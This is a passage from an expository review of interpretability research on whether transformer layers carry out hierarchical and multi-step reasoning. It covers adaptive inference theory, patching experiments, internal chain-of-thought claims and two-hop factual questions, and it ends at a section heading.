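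Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, gave language models a small tree in the prompt and asked for the path between two points. In a 14-billion-weight model, probes could best read both a point's depth and its distance from other points at around layers 25 to 35. Removing the directions the probes found reduced accuracy substantially, so the model seems to use them. But one group of layers represented every depth, and the model wrote out a chain of thought before answering, so the result doesn't suggest that each layer handles one level.

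### First layer or last layer?

*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict the idea that layers climb one level at a time. Liu trained six-layer transformers on the Random Hierarchy Model and concluded that causal models concentrate their processing of the hierarchy in the first layer, while masked models, which see both sides of a missing token, concentrate it in the last.

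The conclusion is based on a specialisation score, which measures how much a layer's attention varies with the relationships between tokens in the tree. Liu calculated the score for sequences that combined known rules in new ways and for "transfer" sequences, in which some symbols had different frequencies.

| Model and layer | New combinations | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, first layer | 0.24 | 0.51 |
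| Causal, second layer | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Masked, last layer | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The first layer of the causal model has the highest score only on the transfer sequences. On new combinations, the second layer's score is twice the first's. Liu reads the first layer's increase from 0.24 to 0.51 as a sign that it learned abstract rules, but the second layer's score falls even more sharply, and one can't tell from the score what either layer computed.

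A high score doesn't identify a level of the tree either. A head that always attends to the previous token would treat siblings differently from distant relatives because siblings are often next to each other. A layer with a low score may still contribute to the computation. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' construction, the first layer puts all its attention on one leaf, while the fourth divides it equally among eight. Both layers perform the same operation at different levels, yet the variance of the attention weights across all 16 leaves is 15 times as high in the first. Liu describes the score in words without giving a formula, so it is unclear how strongly this difference affects the results, but it can't explain why the masked model scored highest in its last layer.

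Liu also says the two kinds of model performed about equally well on transfer sequences, citing 0.51 for both. Those figures are specialisation scores, not accuracy, so they don't show that either model solved the task.

The remaining evidence is that the scores rose as the models memorised their training data, then levelled off as the models began to handle new sequences. The causal model's average score later fell from about 0.6 to 0.5 while, according to Liu, its ability to generalise was still improving. Liu interprets the fall as processing becoming concentrated in fewer layers, but could equally have interpreted a rise as growing specialisation. Liu acknowledges that the link is correlational and that only interventions could show whether these layers cause the models to generalise. The study is therefore weak evidence against a layer-by-layer climb.

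### How large a transformer is enough?

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer can climb one level per layer for a wide class of grammars (*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*). In these grammars, every tree must have the same number of levels, and each hidden symbol must always produce the same number of children, though different symbols can produce different numbers. No symbol can appear among its own descendants, so the language is finite.

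A large enough network could memorise a finite language, but the number of neurons would grow exponentially. The construction avoids this with d transformer layers followed by 5d + 7 extra feedforward layers. In each transformer layer, attention collects the children of each symbol, and the feedforward block looks up their parent. The extra feedforward layers work back down the tree to find which words can come next. For a single tree shape with four levels, two children per symbol and 16 rules per level, the construction needs four transformer layers and 27 extra feedforward layers, each with at most 2,048 neurons.

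The theorem guarantees less than belief propagation provides. It limits the total probability that the model gives to impossible next words, but doesn't require the right probabilities for the possible ones. In the two-symbol grammar above, the sequence A A B continues with B 74 per cent of the time and A 26 per cent. Both are possible, so any split between them would satisfy the theorem.

Nandakumar and colleagues also simplify the attention by making its weights depend only on position and leaving out the softmax. Each layer needs a separate head for every tree shape, which quickly becomes impractical. If the root of a four-level tree has three children and every other hidden symbol can have two or three, there can be about 6.6 billion shapes. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for real collections of parsed sentences. The theorem also doesn't show that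 training would find these weights, or that a transformer with fewer layers would fail.

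## When does depth help a model infer the task?

Depth helps a model infer the task when the result of one layer changes what the next layer should look for. Raj and Reddy study this by having a model use its demonstrations to find the right task in a tree of possible tasks. They compare L layers that each pass d numbers between token positions with one layer that passes all dL numbers at once.

Both models therefore get the same amount of information from the prompt. In a single layer, the choice of all dL numbers is fixed before any information about the task is available, while in a deep model the first few numbers can help determine the rest. Raj and Reddy call this adaptive inference. The idea comes from the statistics of experimental design, where researchers choose each measurement based on earlier results.

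### How layers could choose what to measure

In Raj and Reddy's theory, each layer adds d numbers to a running summary of the task, Φ:

φ(ℓ+1) = (1/N) · Σ λ(ℓ+1)(zᵢ, Φ(ℓ))

Φ(ℓ+1) = Φ(ℓ) with φ(ℓ+1) appended

Here zᵢ is the i-th of N demonstrations, and λ is a function that turns each demonstration into d numbers. A feedforward block selects λ based on Φ(ℓ), which contains everything pooled so far. Attention then averages each of the d numbers over the demonstrations. After the last layer, another feedforward block combines Φ with the query to produce the answer.

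Φ is a task vector. The recognition circuit that Gibson and colleagues found performs one such round, but it encodes a given pair of states the same way in every sequence. In the new theory, the encoding from the second round onwards can depend on the first round's result. The model needs no separate record of what it has measured, because the earlier numbers determine each choice.

The best choice of λ satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning a series of decisions:

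V(ℓ)(Φ) = min over λ of the average of V(ℓ+1)(Φ with φ appended)

V(ℓ)(Φ) is the lowest expected final error achievable after ℓ layers have produced Φ. The equation works backwards from the last layer, after which V is the expected error of the prediction. One layer earlier, each candidate for λ could return a range of values for φ, so the equation averages the final error over those values and selects the candidate with the lowest average. A measurement that reduces the error very little by itself can still be the best choice if it helps the next layer make a more useful one.

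Solving this equation exactly is rarely feasible, so Raj and Reddy use it to define the ideal strategy and then study simpler ones. Braun, Pokutta and Xie (2014), in *Info-Greedy Sequential Adaptive Compressed Sensing*, faced the same difficulty when recovering signals from a few measurements. Their method plans only one step at a time, choosing the measurement that is most informative given the earlier ones.

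### What one number can measure

Raj and Reddy apply the theory to the regression task, y = θ·x + noise, where θ is the list of K coefficients that the model must infer. The entries of x are independent and vary equally. Each layer multiplies y by d chosen combinations of the entries of x and averages the products over the prompt. In a long prompt, this gives

φ = W(θ + ξ)

Each row of W is a direction in which the layer measures θ, and ξ is noise with standard deviation τ in every direction. For example, if W picks out only the third coefficient, the layer gets that coefficient plus noise.

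The noise comes from the demonstrations, so it is the same in every layer, and measuring a direction twice adds no information. The noise would normally average out as the prompt grows, but Raj and Reddy prevent this by making the individual answers noisier in longer prompts. With 512 demonstrations and τ = 0.1, the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of about 2.3, compared with 1 for the part of the answer that follows the rule.

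When the prompt is long and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the extra gradient steps that Bordelon and colleagues studied do not help. Any advantage of depth must therefore come from choosing better directions. That advantage also depends on the limit on communication, because a single layer that could pass all K numbers would obtain all of θ + ξ, and no later layer could add to that.

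### Why a Gaussian prior gives no advantage

Suppose that the coefficients follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, which serves as the prior, the model's starting assumption about θ. After measurements in the directions A, the remaining uncertainty has the covariance matrix

C₀ − C₀Aᵀ[A(C₀ + τ²I)Aᵀ]⁻¹AC₀

where C₀ is the covariance before any measurement. The results of the measurements don't appear in this formula.

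For example, two independent coefficients might have variances of 4 and 1, with a noise variance of 1. Measuring the first coefficient reduces its variance from 4 to 4 − 4²/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A reading of 3 gives an estimate of 2.4, and a reading of −10 gives an estimate of −8, but the variance is 0.8 in both cases. The second coefficient is then more uncertain whatever the first reading was, so a model can plan both measurements in advance without losing anything.

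The same holds for any number of coefficients. The best plan is to measure the dL directions in which θ varies most, and one layer can do this just as well as L layers can.

Braun and colleagues had already made the same point about signals. Adaptive measurement doesn't help with a Gaussian signal if the assumed covariance is correct, but it does if the covariance is wrong, because early results can be used to correct it. It also helped in their simulations when the signal came from one of three Gaussian distributions with different covariances. An early result can indicate which distribution applies and so which directions are still uncertain. Depth could therefore help with priors other than a tree.

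### A three-level tree by hand

In Raj and Reddy's tree prior, each branching point has its own coefficient. A task is a path from the root to a leaf. Each coefficient on the path is positive or negative depending on which way the path turns there, and all the others are zero. Coefficients further down the tree are smaller, so the first turns matter most.

A tree with three levels has seven branching points and eight leaves. Call the root A, its children B and C, B's children D and E, and C's children F and G. The coefficients on the path have sizes 4, 2 and 1. A positive coefficient leads to the first child and a negative one to the second. If the signs along the path are positive, negative and positive, then A = 4, B = −2, E = 1, and the other four coefficients are zero.

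The model may pass three numbers. The table shows what three strategies would measure if there were no noise.

| Strategy | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most variable coefficients | A = 4 | B = −2 | C = 0 |
| One shared direction per level | A = 4 | (B + C)/√2 = −1.41 | (D + E + F + G)/2 = 0.5 |
| Follow the branch | A = 4 | B = −2 | E = 1 |

The first strategy would be best for a Gaussian prior with the same variances. Here it wastes a measurement, because a positive A already implies that C is zero. It never measures the third level, so the last turn remains a guess.

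The second strategy, also fixed in advance, covers all three levels by adding up the coefficients on each level. Only one coefficient per level can be non-zero, so the sign of the sum shows which way the path turns. But adding four coefficients also adds the noise in all four. Dividing the sum by 2 brings the noise back to its usual size but halves the signal.

The third strategy needs three layers. The first measures A, which is positive, so the second measures B. B is negative, so the third measures E. Each measurement picks up one coefficient at full strength. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, this strategy gets the sign of the last turn wrong about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the shared direction. A wrong turn near the root would make all later layers measure coefficients that are zero, but this almost never happens because A is 4, eight times the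 standard deviation of the noise.

Without noise, the model wouldn't need several layers or even three numbers, because the seven coefficients add up to 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 and no other path gives that total. Braun and colleagues note that one noise-free measurement with the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on can similarly recover a whole signal with few non-zero entries. Adaptive inference helps because it keeps weak signals above the noise.

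### How much deeper does it reach?

Raj and Reddy use a tree with eight levels, 255 coefficients and 256 leaves. The coefficient at level m, counting the root as zero, has size κ·α^(m/2). They set α = 0.5, and κ ≈ 0.71 makes the squares of the coefficients on any path add up to 1. A shared direction at level m combines 2^m coefficients, so its signal is only κ·(α/2)^(m/2). Setting each signal equal to the noise τ gives the level at which each strategy starts to fail:

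m(shared) = 2·log(τ/κ) / log(α/2) ≈ 2.8

m(adaptive) = 2·log(τ/κ) / log(α) ≈ 5.6

With τ = 0.1, the signals fall as follows.

| Level, counting the root as 0 | Shared direction | Following the branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Three levels have signals above the noise when directions are shared, and six do when the model follows the branch. If the model identified only the first three turns, the remaining error would be 12 per cent of its starting value, compared with 1.2 per cent for the first six. Real errors are larger because signals just above the noise are still unreliable.

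The adaptive cut-off is twice as deep here only because α is 0.5. In general, the ratio of the adaptive cut-off to the other is 1 + log 2/log(1/α). If α were 0.25, fine distinctions would matter less, and the adaptive cut-off would be only 1.5 times as deep.

Measuring the most variable coefficients one by one is much less efficient than either. It takes seven numbers to cover three levels and 63 to cover six.

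There is independent support for the idea that a tree and adaptive measurement work especially well together. Soni and Haupt (2013), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Recovering Tree Sparse Vectors*, study how to find the k non-zero entries of a list of n numbers from m noisy measurements. They derive how large those entries must be for any method to find them reliably. Apart from constants, the threshold is proportional to

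- √(n·log n / m) with random measurements and no known structure
- √(n·log k / m) with either adaptive measurements or a known tree
- √(k / m) with both

For a list the size of Raj and Reddy's, with n = 255 and k = 8, either advantage alone lowers the threshold by a factor of about 1.6, and both together lower it by a factor of about 13. These figures probably overstate the gain for a transformer. Soni and Haupt compare adaptive measurements with random ones, whereas a trained single layer can use good fixed directions. Their setup also adds new noise to each measurement, so repeating a measurement helps.

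### What trained models do

Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of linear attention transformer to test the theory. Each could pass M numbers in total.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per layer | Feedforward blocks | Error with the tree prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M | 1 | Yes | Lower than the best fixed strategy found, higher than following the branch |
| B | 1 | M | Yes | About the same as the best fixed strategy found |
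| C | 1 | M | No | About the same as measuring the most variable coefficients |

With a Gaussian prior, all three models had about the same error, as predicted. This control shows that the deep model isn't better at regression in general.

With the tree prior, comparing models B and C shows what feedforward blocks add without depth. Model C's prediction must be linear in its measurements. With eight numbers, Raj and Reddy's formula gives it an error of about 0.18, where always answering zero gives 1. Model B can use shared directions because its feedforward blocks can work out a path from a set of signs.

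Model A has more feedforward blocks than B, but the extra computation probably doesn't explain much of A's advantage. B already matched the best fixed strategy that Raj and Reddy found, so more computation on the same M numbers shouldn't have helped it much. A better fixed strategy may exist, because searching all 255 dimensions would have taken too much computation, and they considered only the shared directions and the 15 individual coefficients in the top four levels. But training placed no such restriction on B, and B reached about the same error, which suggests that the search missed little.

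The gap between model A and the branch-following strategy is harder to explain. Raj and Reddy doubled the prompt to 1,024 demonstrations and added layers to the feedforward blocks, but neither made a meaningful difference. Training may fail to find the better strategy. Model A may be even further from the true optimum, because following the branch is a rule of thumb and not a solution of the Bellman equation.

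### Swapping the choice of measurement

A lower error doesn't prove that model A follows a branch. Raj and Reddy tested whether it does by activation patching, using an eight-layer model and the eight-level tree. In each layer of their architecture, a feedforward block produces a key matrix that determines which direction the layer measures. They ran the model on a prompt from one leaf, the donor, and recorded its key matrices. Then they ran it on a prompt from another leaf, the target, and replaced its key matrices with the donor's from a chosen layer onwards.

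In the three-level example, the target path measures A, B and E. A donor whose first turn is negative would measure A, then C, then F or G. For the target, C, F and G are zero, so the second and third measurements would return only noise. A donor that differs only in the last turn measures the same coefficients as the target, so its keys should do no harm. Keys from a distant donor should also do less damage if the patch starts late, when the model has already measured the most important coefficients.

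The results followed this pattern. When Raj and Reddy inserted keys from a donor that branched off early into the early layers, they caused a large error. Keys from donors close to the target in the tree did not have this effect, nor did keys inserted in late layers. Their two controls were no patch and keys from a different prompt for the same leaf. A model that made the same measurements in every prompt would have shown little or no change in any of these conditions.

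This is strong evidence that the intermediate task vector affects what model A measures next, because the attention block still receives the target's own demonstrations and only the choice of direction comes from the donor.

### How much depends on the special architecture?

Raj and Reddy designed the architecture to fit the theory. It keeps the demonstrations unchanged in every layer, stores the task summary in a separate part of the residual stream, and allows each head to pass only one number. An ordinary transformer updates its demonstrations from layer to layer, and its feedforward blocks don't produce key matrices directly.

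They therefore repeated the experiments with standard linear attention and with softmax attention, still limiting each head's keys and values to one number. The errors were higher than before, but these models trained for only a tenth as many steps. The deep model again outperformed the single layer with the tree prior once the budget exceeded about three numbers, so the advantage of depth doesn't require the special key matrices. The softmax comparison is less controlled, because a softmax head can retrieve a different number for each query, which relaxes the limit on communication.

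Raj and Reddy repeated the patching experiment with standard linear attention and got a similar result, but this version is weaker evidence because an ordinary key depends on the whole demonstration, including its y. The donor and target prompts had the same inputs but different answers, because the tasks differed, so the patched keys could have carried some of the donor's answers into the target run. That would also do more damage with distant donors and early patches, even if every layer made fixed measurements. Raj and Reddy don't report a patching experiment with softmax attention.

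### What would a test in a language model need?

Raj and Reddy didn't test language models, and their result may not carry over directly. In their setting, depth helps when each layer can pass on very little information. A language model's layers can pass on far more, so a single layer may be able to collect everything relevant to a simple task. Real tasks also may not form a tree in which each answer determines the next question.

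Language models are known to build up their representation of the task over several layers. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that task vectors become more accurate through the earlier layers as the model extracts information from the demonstrations. A model that made the same measurements in every prompt could also show this improvement.

The closest evidence for an adaptive choice comes from *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They found that a prompt's task vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual demonstrations, and studied what sets the weights. Some of their prompts contained ambiguous demonstrations such as "put → put", which fits both copying a word and giving its past tense, while "go → went" fits only the past tense.

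In one such task, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous, and they received 61 per cent of the attention that the heads forming the task vector gave to the demonstrations. This share fell to 32 per cent when Wang and colleagues stopped the demonstrations from exchanging information, so what the model takes from one demonstration depends partly on the others. Wang and colleagues then transplanted queries and keys separately from values. They found that the exchange of information improved the task vector mainly by changing where the heads attended, while changes in the values had less consistent effects.

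This resembles adaptive inference, but the heads select among demonstrations, whereas Raj and Reddy's model counts every demonstration equally and selects which feature to extract from all of them. Wang and colleagues also didn't show that a first estimate of the task formed in one layer determines what a later layer extracts.

A direct test would need tasks arranged in a known tree. For example, the demonstrations might either translate an English word into French or German, or change its grammatical form to the past tense or plural. Once the middle layers had identified the task as translation, later layers would need evidence about the language and could ignore tense. Researchers would have to include enough tasks, and make the demonstrations ambiguous or noisy enough, that a single layer couldn't identify the full task at once. Otherwise, a negative result would show only that the model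 didn't need adaptive inference.

Patching keys between prompts would have the problem described above, because keys in a language model carry information about the demonstrations themselves. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows this in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompts label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. Heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the position of its label. Heads in the upper layers then match the query's class against those stored classes and copy the corresponding labels.

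When Gao and Gao replaced one sentence with another of the opposite class, the correct label's log-probability lead over the other label fell by 2.87 nats. Copying only the upper-layer keys at the label positions from the changed prompt into the original lowered the lead by 2.35 nats. These keys contain information about the demonstrations, so copying them changes the model's evidence as well as which positions it attends to.

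A better test would patch only the estimate of the broad task type. Researchers could take that estimate from a grammar prompt, insert it in the middle layers at the final position of a translation prompt, and leave the demonstrations unchanged. If the evidence that later layers extract depends on this estimate, their heads should start to extract evidence about tense and plural instead of language. A drop in accuracy wouldn't be enough to show this, because almost any damaging patch could cause one.

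Gao and Gao's controls would carry over well to adaptive inference. They compared each replacement with another sentence of the same class and length, which moved the answer by only 0.08 nats, and each group of heads with random heads from the same layers. They also confirmed their choice of heads on fresh prompts. The equivalent controls would be an estimate from another prompt for the same task and one from a nearby task in the tree. Researchers should also include tasks that share no branches, where an early estimate would give no guidance about what to extract next.

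## Do large language models solve composite tasks layer by layer?

Causal evidence shows that in some two-step tasks, language models produce an intermediate answer in earlier layers and use it in later ones. There is much weaker evidence that subtasks follow a fixed order, each in its own layers.

Yang and colleagues make the boldest claim, that language models have an "internal chain-of-thought". They mean that a model learns the two subtasks of a composite task from the demonstrations at different depths, then applies them to the query in sequence across its layers.

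The researchers built 15 composite tasks and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on them. Some tasks combine knowledge with a change of format, like the antonym task, or with translation. For example, the model is given "Cenepa River" and must name its country in French ("Pérou"). In others, the model must pick an item from a list, such as the last one or the only adjective, and then give its capital city, its antonym or its first letter.

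### Blocking the demonstrations

Yang and colleagues tested up to which layer the model needs to attend to the demonstrations. They blocked all attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards and left the layers below unchanged. If the block starts at the bottom layer, the model gets no information from the demonstrations and can't identify the task. If it starts near the top, the answer doesn't change because the layers below have already extracted the necessary information.

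Between these extremes, as the researchers moved the start of the block upwards, the models first gave an intermediate answer, such as "slow", and then switched to the final one, "Slow". The accuracy curves for the two answers cross in an X shape. A model that learned the whole task at once would have gone straight from useless answers to correct ones.

Because the block changes the answer, this is causal evidence that the capital letter depends on information the model is still reading from the demonstrations after it has read enough to find the antonym. But the test only shows when the model reads the instructions. It doesn't show that the model finds the antonym before it capitalises, because a blocked model can still process the query in all its remaining layers.

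The X could also arise because "slow" is normally written in lower case. A model that gathered evidence about both subtasks at the same rate might still output "slow" until the evidence for the capital letter was strong enough to override that default. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose subtasks that are easy to tell apart, which helps produce the clear pattern.

They also tried the method on 69 prompts from TRACE, a benchmark of complicated instructions, using an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. They blocked only the constraints, such as a required format or tone. The score for output format rose sharply when the block started between layers 17 and 20, while the scores for tone and required content rose gradually. The model therefore seems to process different instructions at different depths. However, these instructions don't build on each other, since a model can write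 in the JSON data format without first determining the tone.

### Transplanting activations into the subtasks

Yang and colleagues next asked whether the model represents each subtask separately. They averaged the residual stream at the final position over 100 prompts for a composite task. They then inserted this average into prompts for one of its subtasks, with no demonstrations, and measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations it restored:

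strength = (accuracy with the transplant − accuracy without demonstrations) / (accuracy with demonstrations − accuracy without them)

If a model finds 10 per cent of antonyms without demonstrations, 90 per cent with them and 70 per cent with the transplant, the strength is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75. The researchers tried every layer and kept the best result.

The reported average strength of 0.66 covers only six of the tasks in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the published scores over all 15 tasks gives 0.60 for that model, 0.57 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.53 for Qwen and 0.48 for Mistral. Scores also vary widely between tasks, as these for Llama-3.1-8B show.

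| Composite task | First subtask | Second subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Find the antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Find the country's capital, then use lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Find the landmark's country, then translate into French | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Choose the last item, then find its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Choose the adjective, then find its antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Choose the last item, then capitalise | 0.44 | 0.99 |

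In each of the 15 tasks, one subtask scores at least 0.88 in this model and the other at most 0.49. The higher-scoring subtask comes first in nine tasks and second in six, so order doesn't explain the difference. Subtasks that need knowledge, such as antonyms and capital cities, score highly in either position. The type of subtask can't fully explain the difference either, because capitalising comes second in two of the tasks above and scores 0.24 in one and 0.99 in the other.

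Yang and colleagues suggest that the second subtask may be more entangled with the result of the first, or that some types of subtask transfer badly. Entanglement with an earlier result can't explain the six tasks where the first subtask is the weak one.

A simpler explanation is that the transplant carries the whole composite task. A model that has picked up "choose the last item, then find its capital" and receives the single word "France" would answer "Paris", because the only item in a list is also the last. "Paris" is also the right answer to the subtask "find the capital", so the model would score nearly 1 without representing that subtask separately. The same applies to all six tasks in which the second subtask is strong, because each begins by choosing from a list.

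The same explanation predicts low scores for the antonym task. A model that applied the whole task to "fast" would answer "Slow", which is wrong for both the capitalising subtask ("Fast") and the antonym subtask ("slow"). The score of 0.24 for capitalising is therefore not evidence that the rule is missing from the activation. The 0.92 for antonyms is more informative, because the model must have found the antonym without adding the capital letter. This model separated the two parts of the task, but not every model did. In Mistral, the scores for the same task were only 0.26 and 0.35.

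These scores don't measure the order of the subtasks, because the researchers picked the best layer separately for each subtask and a score doesn't depend on which layer that was. The transplants are causal evidence that some activations carry a usable subtask, but only the other two tests can support the claim that the subtasks follow a fixed order.

### Does the model use the intermediate answer?

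In the last test, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the residual stream at the final position after every layer, and recorded the ranks of the intermediate and final answers. When the models had to give a country's capital in lower case, so that "France" becomes "paris", the ordinary spelling "Paris" rose in rank in the middle layers, and "paris" overtook it a few layers later. The researchers report the same pattern across their tasks.

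This evidence is correlational. Later layers might turn "Paris" into "paris", but a layer that represented the city without any particular spelling could also favour "Paris" simply because that spelling is far more common in text.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, ran a causal test on a very similar task, in which Llama-3-3B finds an antonym and translates it into Spanish. For example, the model should go from "slow" to "lento" when the Spanish prompt ends with "fast", and from "cold" to "kalt" when a prompt asking for antonyms in German ends with "hot". The researchers took from prompts like the German one the activation in which the intermediate word was most visible, and inserted it into prompts like the Spanish one.

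If the activation contains "cold" and later layers translate whatever antonym they receive, the model should move towards "frío", the Spanish for "cold". Neither prompt would lead to this word by itself. On average, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95 and that of the new Spanish word rose by 0.20, so the model does use the intermediate word. But the score of the German answer also rose, by 0.24, so even where the intermediate word was most visible, the activation also contained either the German word itself or the instruction to translate into German.

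The effect was clearest in the antonym tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of an intermediate answer in some other tasks. When the same model was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens almost never showed the director, even when the model got the year right. Yang and colleagues chose tasks in which one step is often a simple change of format or language, so their results may not apply to chains of facts.

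### A country that the prompt never names

*Latent Concept Disentanglement* gives the best evidence that a model infers a hidden intermediate answer from a prompt of demonstrations and then uses it.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses prompts that pair cities with capitals, such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," which the model has to continue with "Beijing". The prompt does not include the countries' names. The paper also uses universities and landmarks as starting points and telephone calling codes as answers, for more than 40 countries. With 20 demonstrations, Gemma-2-27B answered most of these puzzles correctly.

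The model might go from Shanghai to China to Beijing, or it might link the two cities directly. The researchers tested this with activation patching between different types of question. One prompt pairs universities with calling codes and ends with EPFL, a Swiss university, so the right answer is 41. Another pairs cities with capitals and ends with Birmingham, so the right answer is London. They took the output of selected attention heads at the last token of the EPFL prompt and inserted it into the Birmingham prompt.

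The model should now answer "Bern", the capital of Switzerland, if those heads carry the country, or move towards 41, the Swiss calling code, if they carry the finished answer. One pair of heads in layer 24, out of about 1,500 heads in the model, had an especially strong effect. When the researchers moved this pair's output from university and calling-code prompts to city and capital prompts, the right capital entered the model's top ten answers in at least 73 per cent of cases and came first in over 40 per cent. Before the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

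The researchers also checked whether the EPFL prompt might already contain "Bern". The model gave very little probability to capitals when the prompt asked for calling codes, so the patch was probably not just copying a ready-made answer. The heads supplied the country, and later layers turned it into a capital because the other prompt asked for capitals. This is causal evidence for the order of the two steps, at least at the final position.

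The patching experiment doesn't show where the model worked out the country. Earlier layers may have linked EPFL to Switzerland at the university's own tokens, in which case the heads in layer 24 only retrieved the result. The strength of the effect also varied. In four other transfers from calling codes to capitals, the right capital reached the top ten in 59 to 69 per cent of cases. In two of those transfers, the researchers also patched a pair of heads in layer 35.

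In a separate comparison, layer-24 outputs for prompts about Italy resembled one another and differed from those for prompts about Spain, whatever the type of question. This evidence is correlational but consistent with the same account.

To find the heads that determine the type of answer, the researchers kept the cities or landmarks the same and changed only whether the prompt asked for a capital or a calling code. The heads with the largest causal effect were mostly in deeper layers. Their outputs depended on the type of answer and hardly at all on the country. These outputs were also similar when the researchers shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt showed only that some capital should come next. The causal tests covered one combination of question types and didn't trace a direct path from the country heads to these deeper heads.

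With only two demonstrations, the layer-24 outputs already differed noticeably between countries. But patching them had little effect, and in about 30 per cent of cases the right capital still ranked around 1,000th or lower. The model seems to retrieve the country even with few demonstrations, while the number of demonstrations affects whether later layers use it. This resembles task recognition more than learning a new function, since both facts are already in the weights.

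The 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 has a weaker version of the circuit. With 20 demonstrations, its accuracy ranged from 23 per cent on landmarks and calling codes to 72 per cent on cities and capitals. Two pairs of heads, in layers 15 and 22, had a much smaller causal effect on the answer than those in the large model, and their outputs separated the countries less cleanly. The researchers suggest that larger models have more specialised components, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the smaller one may know fewer of the facts.

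They found similar circuits in the 27-billion-weight model when the hidden link was a company, for example when a product was paired with the city where the company has its headquarters. The layer-24 pair was among the heads with the strongest effects, so these two heads aren't specific to countries.

### Two-hop questions

Before these studies of demonstrations, researchers had looked for the same two steps in ordinary questions. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must get from the song to John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then to Yoko Ono. The prompt states both relations, so the model has to combine known facts but doesn't have to infer the task.

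The researchers excluded questions a model could answer from only part of the prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe what the activation represents. For questions the models answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the end of "Imagine" | Bridge entity, at the final position | Answer, at the final position |
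|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, John Lennon becomes readable at the song title before Yoko Ono becomes readable at the final position. This supports a sequence of steps that runs across positions as well as layers. At the final position alone, the answer becomes readable before the bridge entity in three of the six models. Yang and colleagues decoded only the final position, so their method could miss an intermediate answer computed at another position.

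The averages are also a rough guide because the columns cover different subsets of the correctly answered questions. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the song title in only 46 to 75 per cent of those questions, and the answer at the final position in 71 to 86 per cent.

Being able to decode an entity is only correlational evidence that the model uses it. To test for a causal role, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the end of the song title, in seven consecutive layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They found signs of information moving between the two positions in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions. However, this count includes cases in which they only decoded the bridge entity at the final position, so the share with causal evidence may be lower, and the combined figure doesn't show by how much.

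They also studied questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. They suspected that the model had found the bridge entity too late, in layers after those that store the second fact. To give the model more layers to finish, they took an activation from a later layer and inserted it at the same position in an earlier one. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

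This fits the idea that some models run out of useful layers. But a question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 combinations. The researchers say the method isn't practical unless someone can choose the layers in advance. A successful patch also doesn't prove that lateness caused the original failure, because running part of the computation twice might help for other reasons.

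A model may also fail to use a bridge entity that can be read from its internal states. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tests this with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the model uses the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, recalling him more strongly should bring its answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". According to Yang and colleagues, the models in this study often recalled the bridge entity reliably but used it inconsistently.

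Two studies from 2026 disagree about how regular the order is. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that the bridge entity was clearly visible by layer 5 at the token for the first relation. After that layer, the final answer became more probable at the token for the second relation. These correlational readings match the order that Biran and colleagues found.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that order in two-hop questions too, but not in longer ones. In Llama-3-8B, the answer to a four-hop question became readable at the final position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question only at layer 5.6. A model that worked strictly hop by hop couldn't produce the answer before the bridge entity. But the early answer may be little more than a guess. Disrupting early activations at the last few tokens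 changed Llama's answer much less than disrupting the subject did. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, the early activations at the last tokens mattered more.

### Hidden context and depth

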